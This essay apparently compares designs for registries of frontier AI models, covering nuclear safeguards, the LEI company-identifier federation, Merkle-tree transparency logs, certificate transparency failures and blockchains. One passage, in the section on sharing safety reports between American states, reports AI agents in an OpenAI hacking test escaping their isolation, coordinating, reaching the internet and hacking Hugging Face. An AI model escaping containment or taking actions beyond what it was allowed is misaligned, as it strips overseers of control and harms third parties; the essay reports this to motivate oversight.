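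The closest recent diplomacy has come to a registry is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could become a useful collection of test results, but the declaration doesn't require anyone to list their models. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

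Since 2023, China has supported talks at the UN about an international institution for AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements on the subject, which call for a global framework, monitoring and early warning, but none of which proposes a registry of models.

### How nuclear material accounting works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the system that these proposals most often copy. Its inspections and accounting rules, known as safeguards, are meant to show that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

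Operators at each nuclear plant measure the uranium and plutonium they hold and record what arrives and leaves. A national authority gathers these records and reports them to the IAEA. Most states must first submit a full inventory and then report changes to it. The IAEA keeps the reports in a central database, which McKernon and colleagues describe as open only to authorised staff and member states.

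The accounts depend on a simple sum:

**unaccounted material = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − measured closing stock**

A plant that started the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 20 and shipped 15 should have 105 left. If inspectors measure 104, they have to find out whether measurement error explains the missing kilogram. This matters because the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

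Besides reviewing the accounts, inspectors seal containers and install cameras so that they can tell if anyone moved material between visits. They also study satellite images and take dust samples, which can reveal traces of material that a state never declared. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

The results show that proving a list is complete is harder than proving its entries are correct. In 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for 75 of the 190 states under safeguards. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking whether they had any undeclared material.

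Iran shows both ways such a system can fail. The IAEA concluded that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three locations, which were part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Inspectors needed other evidence because the accounts did not include this material. Then, after military attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped sending accounting reports. By 3 September, the IAEA (2025) had received none for any Iranian facility under safeguards since the attacks.

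Exemptions can also weaken the system. States with very little nuclear material can sign a simplified agreement, and the older version suspends both their duty to submit an initial inventory report and the IAEA's right to inspect. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to reach sound conclusions about those states. An AI registry that excused countries with no declared frontier developers would have the same problem, since it would rely on their own declarations.

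### Would states accept the same system for AI?

States accepted nuclear safeguards partly because they got something in return. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the nuclear powers agreed in exchange to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament.

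AI chips could serve the same purpose as reactor technology. Belfield suggests that only developers who submit to oversight should be able to gather enough advanced chips for a frontier run, and governments could offer other countries chips on similar terms. The offer would appeal most to countries that have to import their chips, while China, which designs its own, would have less to gain. Access to AI models would be an even weaker incentive, because developers already give some powerful ones away. In July 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which it called the largest open model by number of parameters.

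The second condition was that inspectors had something to count. Chips partly meet this condition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that, like nuclear material, they are expensive, countable and made by a small number of suppliers. But they give off no radiation, so border guards can't find them with radiation detectors. A finished model is even harder to account for, because copying the weights leaves the original in place, and an inventory like those kept for plutonium wouldn't show that a copy had been taken.

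Capabilities can't be counted. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an "IAEA for AI" without an equivalent of physical measurement would copy the institution but not the knowledge that makes it work. Belfield replies that inspectors could watch the training run instead, since it needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. This is a good answer for declaring large runs, but it doesn't help much with judging how dangerous the resulting model is. An AI agency would therefore be better at confirming M's compute than its test results.

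Nuclear safeguards also had the backing of both superpowers, which wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The United States and China agree on some technical points about AI. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that official drafts in both countries set similar compute thresholds for the most advanced systems, at 10^26 to 10^27 operations. The two countries could therefore probably agree on what to declare.

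The United States and China may not join the same organisation. In 2026 each launched its own international AI initiative, and Kazakhstan was the only country to sign up to both, according to IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules*. A registry run by either group would miss most of the other's models. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expected several overlapping institutions rather than a single world body.

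Inspections can also reveal secrets. In the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, governments needed inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, but the visits were also a chance to spy. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, points out that the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections. An AI treaty could similarly cover only what states can see from outside, such as the size of data centres.

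Finally, governments had decades to extend safeguards. The first rules, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency could also start small, perhaps with declarations of planned training runs, but it would have much less time to expand because the number of models above any fixed compute threshold rises every year.

### Objections to a single registry

A single registry would be an attractive target for attackers because it could hold the locations of each developer's computers, descriptions of their security and the results of dangerous-capability tests. A thief who wanted M's weights would learn a lot from its file, and could learn as much about every rival model from the same database.

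The damage from a breach would be limited because the models and their training data would stay with the developers. McKernon and colleagues also propose collecting only what the registry needs and protecting it to recognised security standards, but their list of fields is still long. A safer design would leave security details with the developers and let officials request them, as the EU does with technical documentation, though officials would then have to wait for them in an emergency.

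Secrecy also creates a risk that the registry's staff will alter entries. A developer could compare its entry with its own copy and complain about a change, but nobody else would notice one that suited both the developer and the office. Neither proposal offers a safeguard against this.

A single registry would also make it easier for the government of the day to control the industry, because officials could suspend a model's entry. Governments can already restrict models without a registry, however. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

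The best protection against misuse of a registry is a law that limits the reasons for removing a developer. Hadfield and colleagues give only one reason, an inadequate or deceptive filing. The law could rule out all others and give developers a quick appeal to a court. An international registry would need more protection, because its weaker members might have little influence over enforcement, as is already the case at the IAEA.

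Officials also might not understand the information they receive. New York's AI office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, less than four months before its register takes effect. A model registry would need people who can tell whether a reported compute figure is plausible and whether a developer's safety tests were sound.

McKernon and colleagues argue that the government should run the registry itself, because doing so would build the expertise that officials lack. They oppose handing much of the work to contractors, partly because of conflicts of interest. Their argument is convincing over several years but not for the first year, when staff would be learning from the companies they oversee. A single registry would at least keep several offices from competing for the same few specialists.

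Developers may worry most that registration will turn into licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and they would not let it impose safety standards. But they list licensing, mandatory off-switches and audits among the measures it could later make possible. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundational step for governments that decide they need licences. So the worry is reasonable, although a government would still have to pass further rules to introduce licensing.

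A registry can also become a licensing system through practice, as in China, where officials review models before companies release them. A national law could prevent this by making registration automatic once a filing is complete. An official who disliked a model would then have to use some other law to stop its sale. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose offers no such protection, because its technical body would approve or refuse training runs from the start.

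## How would a federated registry work?

In a federated registry, New York, California and the EU would each keep their own file on model M, and common rules would link the files. Most existing laws and offices could stay unchanged. No government has proposed such a registry for AI models, so the best evidence comes from a federation that gives identification codes to companies and from designs for directories of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

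In a federated registry, public bodies can each run their own registry and exchange records, or developers can keep the records and let officials query them. In the EU, developers already keep their models' technical documentation and provide it when the AI Office asks for it.

Leaving records with developers keeps trade secrets off government computers, but officials then depend on the firm they are investigating. A developer expecting trouble could edit a test report before handing it over, and a bankrupt one might have nobody left to answer requests. The law would have to set how long developers keep records and how quickly they reply to requests. Developers should also give the registry a cryptographic commitment to each record, such as a hash, on the day they create it, so that officials could detect later changes. This arrangement suits long or dangerous documents, such as full test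 results. A public body should hold the basic facts about each model, because officials may need them when the developer isn't answering.

### A working federation for companies

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company in financial transactions. Regulators backed it after they struggled during the 2008 financial crisis to work out which firms owed money to which.

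A company applies to an accredited issuer, such as Bloomberg or the London Stock Exchange. The issuer checks the company's name and address, against an official source where it can, and assigns the company a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) accredits the issuers and publishes their records in one index that anyone can search. Companies are supposed to renew their records every year. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counted 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June.

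The federation can also replace a member. When the Zagreb stock exchange stopped issuing codes in 2026, about 2,200 Croatian records moved to a newly accredited issuer. The companies kept their codes, so banks that used the codes did not have to change anything.

### Common fields

Registries can exchange records only if they use the same terms in the same way. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a design for a directory of AI agents, requires federated registries to agree on a standard format for descriptions, a protocol for querying one another, and authorities they all trust to confirm identities.

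For AI models, the members could start with a few of the fields that McKernon and colleagues propose: developer, model name, version, release date and training compute. Each field needs a definition and a date, because two registries could hold different figures and both be right. For example, model M's training compute is 3 × 10^26 operations at release and 3.3 × 10^26 after fine-tuning in October 2027.

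Observers disagree about how similar the American state laws are. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that overlapping state rules produce friction, while the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds "overwhelming convergence" between New York and California. Carnegie's view is stronger on common fields, because both states use the same compute threshold and New York's March amendments copied several of California's provisions (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Matching the states' records of firms with the EU's records of models would be harder.

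### A common identifier

Suppose New York lists 9 models, California lists 8 and the EU lists 7. Without a common identifier, officials know only that the number of distinct models is between 9 and 24. It is 9 if every model on the two shorter lists is also on New York's, and 24 if no model appears on more than one list.

With a common identifier, they can count the overlaps:

**total = sum of the lists − models shared by each pair + models on all three**

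Suppose the New York, California and EU lists have 24 entries in total, counting repeats. New York and California have 6 models in common, New York and the EU have 5, and California and the EU have 5. Four of these models are on all three lists, so the number of distinct models is 24 − 16 + 4 = 12.

If each pair of registries compared lists privately and published only the size of the overlap, officials would know the 6, 5 and 5 but not the 4, which is the number of models on all three lists. That number could be anywhere from 3 to 5, so the total could be 11, 12 or 13. Agreements between pairs of governments would narrow the range a great deal but would not give an exact total.

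Comparing model names would resolve some cases, and each confirmed match between two entries would lower the maximum by one. But a developer may sell one model under several names, and one registry may list a whole family where another lists each version separately. The identifier therefore needs a part for the family and a part for the version.

A model's identifier could consist of the developer's Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) followed by a number for the model. The first registry to receive a filing would check that no other member had already assigned a number, then assign one that the other registries would reuse. A developer without an LEI would have to get one, which is a small burden for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

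### A directory of who holds what

A directory lists each identifier and the registries that hold a record under it, and it can be very small. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of listing AI agents, from a central list to systems with no central store. One of them, the NANDA Index, has entries of at most 120 bytes, about the length of a short sentence. Each entry is digitally signed and points to a fuller description stored elsewhere, so the publisher can change the description without changing the index.

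M's directory entry would need its identifier, its developer's LEI, the names of the registries with a file on it, and the date of the last change. The Commission will learn of M in February 2027, months before its release, and publishing even this much then would reveal to rivals that a large training run was under way. The entry should stay restricted to officials until the developer announces the model.

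Searches could also alert a developer to an investigation, for example if it saw that California officials had looked up M six times in a week. NANDA offers a second, private address for descriptions, which helps hide who is looking. A model directory could do the same for officials while keeping a log for auditors.

Whoever runs the directory could block access to every registry, so the members should not depend on one operator. NANDA's developers plan to host their index at 15 universities. In a federation, each member could keep a full copy of the directory.

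### Authenticated queries

Suppose a California official wants New York's file on a model. The official sends a signed request with the model's identifier and the reason for asking. New York's system confirms the signature with an authority that both states trust, checks which fields California may see, and returns only those. Both states log the exchange.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, "split-horizon governance", in which each registry makes a little information public and shares the rest only with authenticated partners. This lets each government apply its own secrecy rules to its own records. Each government could also refuse requests from the others, so the members should agree in advance which requests they must answer and how fast. Otherwise a member such as California could wait weeks for a record it needs that day.

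### Copying versus pointing

Members can copy one another's records or point to them. With copies, California can still read New York's file on M when New York's system is down. But copies go out of date, and each one is another target for theft. Pointers always lead to the current record and leave its owner in control, but they don't work when the owner's system is down.

AGNTCY, another directory in Singh and colleagues' comparison, makes copies safer by computing each record's address from its contents. Anyone with a copy can repeat the calculation to check that it is identical to the original, because changing a single character produces a different address. The calculation can't show whether a newer version exists.

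Registries in a federation should probably copy each other's basic information about models every day, but only link to sensitive records. A hospital could then check whether a model is registered even during an outage, while test results would stay in one place.

### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one registry accepts a filing made to another. The American state laws already have a version of this. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), it works in three steps:

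- a state agency designates a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own
- a developer files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard
- the state then treats compliance with that standard as compliance with its own rule, and a breach of one as a breach of the other

California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits.

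These provisions let states recognise only federal rules, so Illinois can't use them to accept a New York disclosure statement, although the two forms require nearly the same information. Illinois would probably need to amend its law to do so. Large developers would save only a little time, since they can fill in both forms in an afternoon. Officials would benefit more, because a firm that changed its address or owners would have to correct only one record.

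### Conflicting entries

Some conflicts are only apparent, like M's two compute figures. Others are errors, and the federation needs to decide whose entry counts.

One solution is to give each field an owner. The registry that assigned M's identifier would be responsible for its name, developer and compute. Each government would own the entries about its own decisions, so New York could suspend M in New York without changing its status in the EU. A registry that disagreed with another's entry could attach a dated objection but not overwrite it. Readers would see both until the owner resolved the objection.

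The members also need a deadline for resolving disputes. The LEI system lets users challenge a record, and GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) found that issuers took four days on average to close a challenge in February, down from seven the month before. Company names and addresses are easy to check, but a dispute about compute could take much longer because officials would have to examine the developer's own logs.

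### Model M in a federation

Suppose New York, California and the EU form a federation before M's training begins. New York would have to start asking for model names, California would have to start a list, and the Commission would have to agree to share its notifications.

| Date | Event | What goes on record | What the other members see |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Training begins | The Commission records the notification and assigns an identifier | A restricted directory entry |
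| June 2027 | The firm prepares to sell M | New York adds its own file under the same identifier | A pointer to New York's file |
| 1 July 2027 | Sales begin | California adds M's transparency report; the directory entry becomes public | The report, and M's status in each place |
| October 2027 | The firm fine-tunes M | New York records 3.3 × 10^26 operations | A notice that the EU's figure is older |
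| November 2027 | M helps someone carry out a cyberattack in which a patient dies | New York receives an incident report | A notice that a report exists |

The notice helps most in November, when California could learn of the attack up to 12 days before its own report is due and ask New York for the details. New York gets its report within 72 hours, while California's deadline is 15 days.

The European Commission might not get incident reports filed in New York. The state's law lets it share them with "other governmental entities", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but it is unclear whether that includes foreign ones. Even if it does, New York would have to choose to share the reports.

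The federation would also help buyers. A hospital could look up M in any of the three registries, instead of finding only M's developer on New York's list.

### Sharing safety reports between American states

Narayan proposes a more limited federation that could begin sooner. The proposal, which appeared in the legal publication Lawfare in September 2026, starts from an incident that July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

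An incident like this can affect people in any state, but few states have a law entitling them to a report. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

New York is well placed to do this because its AI office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, and state financial regulators are used to sharing systems. Their national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), has members from all 50 states and runs a joint licensing system and registry for them, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. State officials quoted by Dodd Frank Update say such technology has made exchanging information much quicker. By using an existing platform, the states would avoid having to build a new one and negotiate who may log in.

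New York's office can already share incident reports at its discretion, so the plan needs no new legislation. The plan's main weakness is that the office could stop sharing at any time or withhold the most important reports. The power that Davis Wright Tremaine describes covers incident reports, but sharing the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, which would give the earliest warning about unreleased models, might need a separate legal basis.

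The reports would remain exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but each receiving state has its own public records law. If one of those laws had no suitable exemption, a journalist there could obtain a report that New York had kept secret. New York could require a confidentiality agreement before sharing reports, but the agreement might not override the other state's statute.

Illinois and California use emergency agencies, not financial regulators, so both would need special access to the platform. Financial regulators in the other states would have access but might have nobody who could judge a report about an AI model escaping its test environment.

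Sharing reports would not create a registry, because officials in Ohio could read about an incident involving M without knowing what else New York had on file about M. New York's reporting form doesn't require the model's name. Adding a common identifier to the form would help and take little effort, and New York's office could probably do it through its own regulations.

### What a federation gains from local control

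A federation lets each government keep its own laws. New York can tighten its rules without the EU's approval, and a member that distrusts another's records can stop relying on them. According to *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, the main security advantage of federated designs is that clear ownership makes it possible to block one registry without everyone's consent. The paper rates designs like AGNTCY's higher than federated ones for detecting changes to records.

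A federation can also survive the loss of a member. President Trump ended the federal reporting requirement with one order in January 2025. If several states had held copies of the reports, the records would have remained available and only new federal filings would have stopped. This protection requires members to copy each other's records, because a pointer to a closed registry no longer gives access to them.

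Singh and colleagues favour federated designs for AI agents, arguing that central ones create a single point of failure and tie users to one supplier. But their paper compares designs without measuring how well any of them performed, and several of its authors helped to develop NANDA or AGNTCY. *AgentHub* (2025), another proposal for listing agents, notes that nearly all mainstream software registries are centralized and predicts that a central registry will be useful for agents too.

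The success of central software registries is weak evidence that a central registry would work for AI models, because programmers choose to publish on those sites and no government gives up authority when they do. Governments would federate their model registries mainly because none of them can make the others file with a single office.

### Uneven quality and gaps

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) system shows how far the quality of records can vary under one set of rules. At the end of June 2026, only 62 percent of its codes were in good standing, and companies had let about 1.2 million records lapse. The renewal rate was 89.8 percent in Japan but 2.2 percent in China. Renewal can also be poor in countries with strong institutions. In the United States, the rate was 34.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to GLEIF's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Business Report* (2025).

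A lapsed record may still be correct, but nobody has confirmed it recently. GLEIF's quality score evidently doesn't measure whether records are up to date, since it averaged 99.99 in February 2026, when more than a third of codes had lapsed. A model federation should publish each member's share of overdue records, as GLEIF does in its quarterly reports.

Records on frontier models would be easier to keep current than records on millions of companies. A registry with a few dozen developers can telephone each one that misses a deadline, and New York and Illinois can fine late filers. The greater risk is that some member registries would check filings less carefully than others. Even in the LEI system, issuers could fully confirm basic company details against public sources for only 87.9 percent of codes. Few public sources exist for a model's training compute, so a careless registry's figures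 could look as reliable as a careful one's.

A federation also can't list a model that no member knows about. If China doesn't join, its unreleased models would be missing from the directory. Differences between members' thresholds leave smaller gaps. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have an entry in the EU but not in New York or California. The directory should show which members would have required a filing, so that readers don't mistake a missing entry for a violation.

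### Choosing the laxest registry

If a filing in one place counted everywhere, developers would have a reason to file wherever the rules were weakest. Registries that depended on fees, or governments that wanted to attract AI companies, might then compete by asking for less.

Current AI laws limit developers' ability to choose the most lenient registry because they apply wherever a firm does business. A developer can't escape New York's rules by filing in Illinois as long as it sells its model in New York. Mutual recognition would weaken that protection. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 and New York will not, so if Illinois accepted a New York filing as full compliance, developers could avoid the audits.

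Members of a federated registry can keep the member with the weakest rules from setting the standard by accepting each other's factual records but not each other's findings of compliance. Illinois could accept New York's record of who owns a developer and still require its own audit. The developer would enter its details once but would still have to meet the strictest rules among the states where it sold its model. This would save firms less paperwork than accepting compliance findings too, but the tradeoff is reasonable.

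## What would a public ledger add?

Whether a registry is centralized or federated, outsiders have to trust that nobody running it has quietly rewritten its records. A public ledger makes much of that trust unnecessary, because anyone who saves a short code summarizing the ledger can later check that the entries it covers are all still there and unchanged. Chrome has relied on such ledgers since 2015 to police the certificates that identify websites. The frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois, California and the EU don't require a public ledger, but either kind of registry could add one.

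### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, which certificate logs use, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody has found a practical way to construct a file that matches a given SHA-256 code, or two files that have the same one.

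A registry could publish one hash of its entire contents every evening, but checking a single record would then require a copy of everything. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the ledger holds eight records and M's is the sixth. The operator hashes each record (h1 to h8), then repeatedly hashes neighbouring pairs together until only one hash, the root, is left.

```
                     root
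              /                \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
      / \       / \        / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Changing any record changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it with the number of records.

To prove that M's record is in the ledger, the operator gives the reader the record and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The reader then does four things:

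1. hashes the record to get h6
2. combines h5 with h6 to get h56
3. combines h56 with h78 to get h5678
4. combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the published root

An inclusion proof is a list of hashes that links a record to the ledger's published root. If combining them with the record's own hash produces that root, the record is in the ledger, because nobody could find hashes that lead from a false record to the true root. The proof grows by one hash each time the ledger doubles in size, so a ledger of a million records needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), a design for auditing AI agents, cites earlier research that found 3 kilobytes of proof enough for 80 million events.

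A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added records. Suppose a reader saved the root when the ledger had six records. That root combined h1234 with h56. The operator now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reader combines the first two and checks that the result matches the saved root, then combines all three and checks the result against the current root. If both match, the first six records are unchanged. If the operator had altered record 2, h1234 would be different and the first result would not match the saved root.

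The proof works only if somebody kept the old root. If nobody did, the operator could rebuild the whole tree from altered records, and every later check would succeed.

A ledger of frontier models might hold only a few thousand entries, so readers could download all of it and recompute the root. The short proofs would matter more if buyers' software had to check M's entry automatically, without a copy of the ledger.

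### Why readers must compare copies

An operator could also keep two ledgers. It could show California officials one in which New York has suspended M, and show a hospital another in which M is in good standing. Each ledger would have its own root and pass every inclusion and consistency check. The officials and the hospital would discover the deception only by comparing roots. Because the operator signed both, two different roots for the same number of records would prove that it had cheated.

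*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2014) suggested that browsers and websites pass signed roots to one another during ordinary connections, a process known as gossip. Laurie, a Google engineer who helped design the system, argued that nobody would need to trust a log because anyone could check it. But the later specification, *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), leaves the comparison of copies of a log out of scope and concedes that, until a method exists, users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

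An easier option for a small registry is to appoint witnesses. Each witness checks that a new root is consistent with the last one it saw, then signs it. Suppose New York, California, the European Commission and a university act as witnesses for the ledger that holds M, and readers accept only roots that three of them have signed. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures from four witnesses, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both.

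### The break-in that led to Certificate Transparency

The longest-running test of public ledgers is in website certificates. A certificate is a file in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. Browsers trust several hundred authorities, and in 2011 any of them could issue a certificate for any site without the site's owner finding out.

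That summer, someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including some for Google and Microsoft. On 28 August, an attacker used one of them to intercept connections in Iran. According to SecurityWeek, the breach exposed about 300,000 Iranians. The intruder controlled all eight of the firm's certificate servers and altered log files to hide the break-in.

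DigiNotar had known of the breach for more than a month. It had no complete record of the fake certificates, so nobody may ever learn how many there were. When browser makers stopped trusting the firm, the Dutch government lost certificates it relied on, and for a time people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear goods through customs electronically. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

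A Google team responded with Certificate Transparency, which it introduced in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a preliminary version to several public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt. In the original design, this is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the receipts to the certificate.
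4. The browser rejects certificates that have too few receipts. Under Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy, a certificate needs two, or three if it lasts more than 180 days, from at least two different operators.
5. Website owners and monitoring services watch the logs for certificates that nobody asked for.

The fourth step gives authorities a reason to take part, since few customers would pay for a certificate that browsers reject. An AI registry would need a similar incentive, such as buyers' software that blocks calls to any model without a receipt.

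### What the logs exposed

On 14 September 2015, an authority owned by the security company Symantec issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google found the certificate through the logs. The certificate came from an internal test and was valid for only one day.

Symantec disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found more within minutes by checking the logs. A second audit by Symantec found another 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered, together over a hundred times its first count. Chrome required logging only for the most expensive type of certificate at the time, so the logs covered only part of what Symantec had issued.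 Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. The episode is a good argument for letting outsiders read a registry, because Symantec could not say how large its own problem was.

However, a log is of little use if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service that looks up website names. The certificates were in the public logs throughout. The service's owner, Cloudflare, runs logs and sells monitoring, yet it learned of the problem from outsiders in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that its alerts ignored certificates for numerical addresses and that it had too many certificates to review by hand. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone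 had misused the twelve.

A developer with five or ten models would have far fewer entries to watch, but someone would still have to check for false entries under its name and for changes in its rivals' entries.

### How logs fail

On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program computed a root for a log called Yeti 2022 that differed from the one the operator had signed. The mismatch came from one wrong bit in the hash of one of the log's more than 65 million certificates. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably flipped the bit before the operator signed the root.

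The operator could not repair the log. To make the records match the signed root, it would have had to invent a certificate that had the faulty hash, which is not feasible. Signing a corrected root for the same number of records would have looked exactly like tampering. Browsers therefore stopped relying on the log for new certificates. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) counts seven earlier failures, none of which affected web users, because each certificate carried receipts from more than one log.

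Other logs have failed in more ordinary ways:

- DigiCert (2020) shut down a log after finding that intruders might have obtained its signing key.
- In March 2022, the operator of the log Oak 2022 found 370 corrupted entries. It recovered the correct data from a copy that Google kept, according to the incident report *Oak 2022* (2022).
- DeBlasio (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, announced the end of several logs after database failures that their operator could not reverse.

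A model ledger should exist in at least two places under different operators, with a full copy somewhere else and a plan for closing. When DigiCert announced in June 2026 that it would shut down some old certificate logs, users complained that they could not download them in time, and the company delayed part of the closure. Model records may need to last longer than these logs, because certificates expire within months, while officials may need a ten-year-old record of a model.

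### What a log costs

*End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, was spending close to a million dollars a year on cloud services for its original logs. Each database had grown to between 7 and 10 terabytes, and clients that tried to read a whole log sometimes overloaded it.

A newer design stores the tree as ordinary files that anyone can download. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) cites an estimate of about $10,000 a year to run one such log on a single server. The new logs also add each certificate before returning a receipt, so operators can no longer break the promise to add it within 24 hours.

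Those costs come from handling enormous numbers of certificates. A thousand one-kilobyte model entries would fit in a megabyte, so nearly all of a model ledger's budget would go to staff and security.

### Transparency log or blockchain?

A blockchain is also a public ledger, but no single operator runs it. Many computers each hold a copy and run shared software to agree on the next batch of entries. Each batch contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry would invalidate every later batch.

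| | Transparency log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | A named operator | Whichever computers the shared rules select |
| What readers must trust | That someone compares copies of the log | That no group controls enough of the network to rewrite it |
| Cost | A server and staff | A fee for each entry, and the cost of the whole network |
| Who may file | Whoever the operator's published rules admit | Usually anyone who pays the fee |
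| Who answers for mistakes | The operator | Often nobody in particular |
| How the rules change | The operator and the readers' software makers decide | Enough of the network must adopt new software |

Laurie objected in 2014 that Bitcoin, the first blockchain, wasted energy and replaced one set of trusted parties with another, those who controlled the process of agreement. The energy objection is weaker now because some large blockchains no longer depend on power-hungry computing, but the trust objection still holds.

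A blockchain is most useful when the parties can't agree on anyone to run the ledger. A model registry already has an operator with legal duties, and it can only accept filings from developers it has identified. Even on a blockchain, the registry would still need an office to check them. *Trustless Provenance Trees* (2026) examines registries in which an operator submits entries on users' behalf and shows that the blockchain alone cannot establish who started an entry. New York could in principle file an entry in the name of M's developer, and readers would be unable to tell. The developer should therefore sign its own entries on any kind of ledger.

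Public blockchain registries for AI agents already exist under a standard called ERC-8004, which gives each agent an identity and lets others post feedback about it. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found that 108 accounts were behind 29,626 entries on one blockchain, and that a single account had written all the feedback on another. Anyone can register cheaply, so an entry shows little more than that someone paid for it.

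Proposed ledgers for models record similar information to ordinary registries. *Confidential Model Sharing Protocol for Distributed Transfer Learning and Blockchain-Governed Access* (2026) describes an entry with nine fields, including the owner, version, access policy and "parent" model, which lets readers trace a fine-tuned model to its source. The model is stored separately and encrypted. The entry has no field for training compute or safety tests because the design is meant to help people share models, rather than help officials supervise them.

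The two kinds of ledger also combine well. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) keeps detailed training logs on ordinary computers and puts only their Merkle root on a blockchain. A model registry could post its daily root the same way, making it much harder to show two readers different histories. Witnesses give similar protection without transaction fees, so a blockchain would be worth adding mainly if governments did not trust one another's witnesses.

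Transparency logs also leave some organizations in control. Browser makers decide which certificate logs to accept, and most large certificate authorities other than Let's Encrypt send their certificates mainly to logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, according to the 2026 data in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*. Whoever decides which model ledgers to accept would have the same kind of power, so the admission rules could become a target for capture.

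### Committing to a secret record

Certificate logs are public, so DigiCert tells customers who want to keep a web address out of them to use private certificates. A model registry can't let developers leave out whatever they want to hide, because those details are often the ones that matter most to officials.

The registry can commit to a hidden record by publishing its hash, but the hash hides the record only if nobody can guess its contents. Suppose M's developer publishes the hash of M's training compute, rounded to two significant figures, and everyone knows that the figure is at least 10^25 and below 10^28. That range contains 270 possible figures, 90 for each power of ten (1.0 to 9.9). A rival can hash all 270 on a laptop in less than a thousandth of a second and find that only 3.0 × 10^26 matches.

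The remedy is to join a long random value to the record before hashing it:

**commitment = hash(random value, record)**

If the random value has 256 bits, there are about 10^77 possibilities for each of the 270 figures, which is too many to guess. To reveal the record later, the developer shares it along with the random value. The reader hashes the two together and compares the result with the published commitment. The developer can't substitute a different figure, because it would have to find another input with the same hash.

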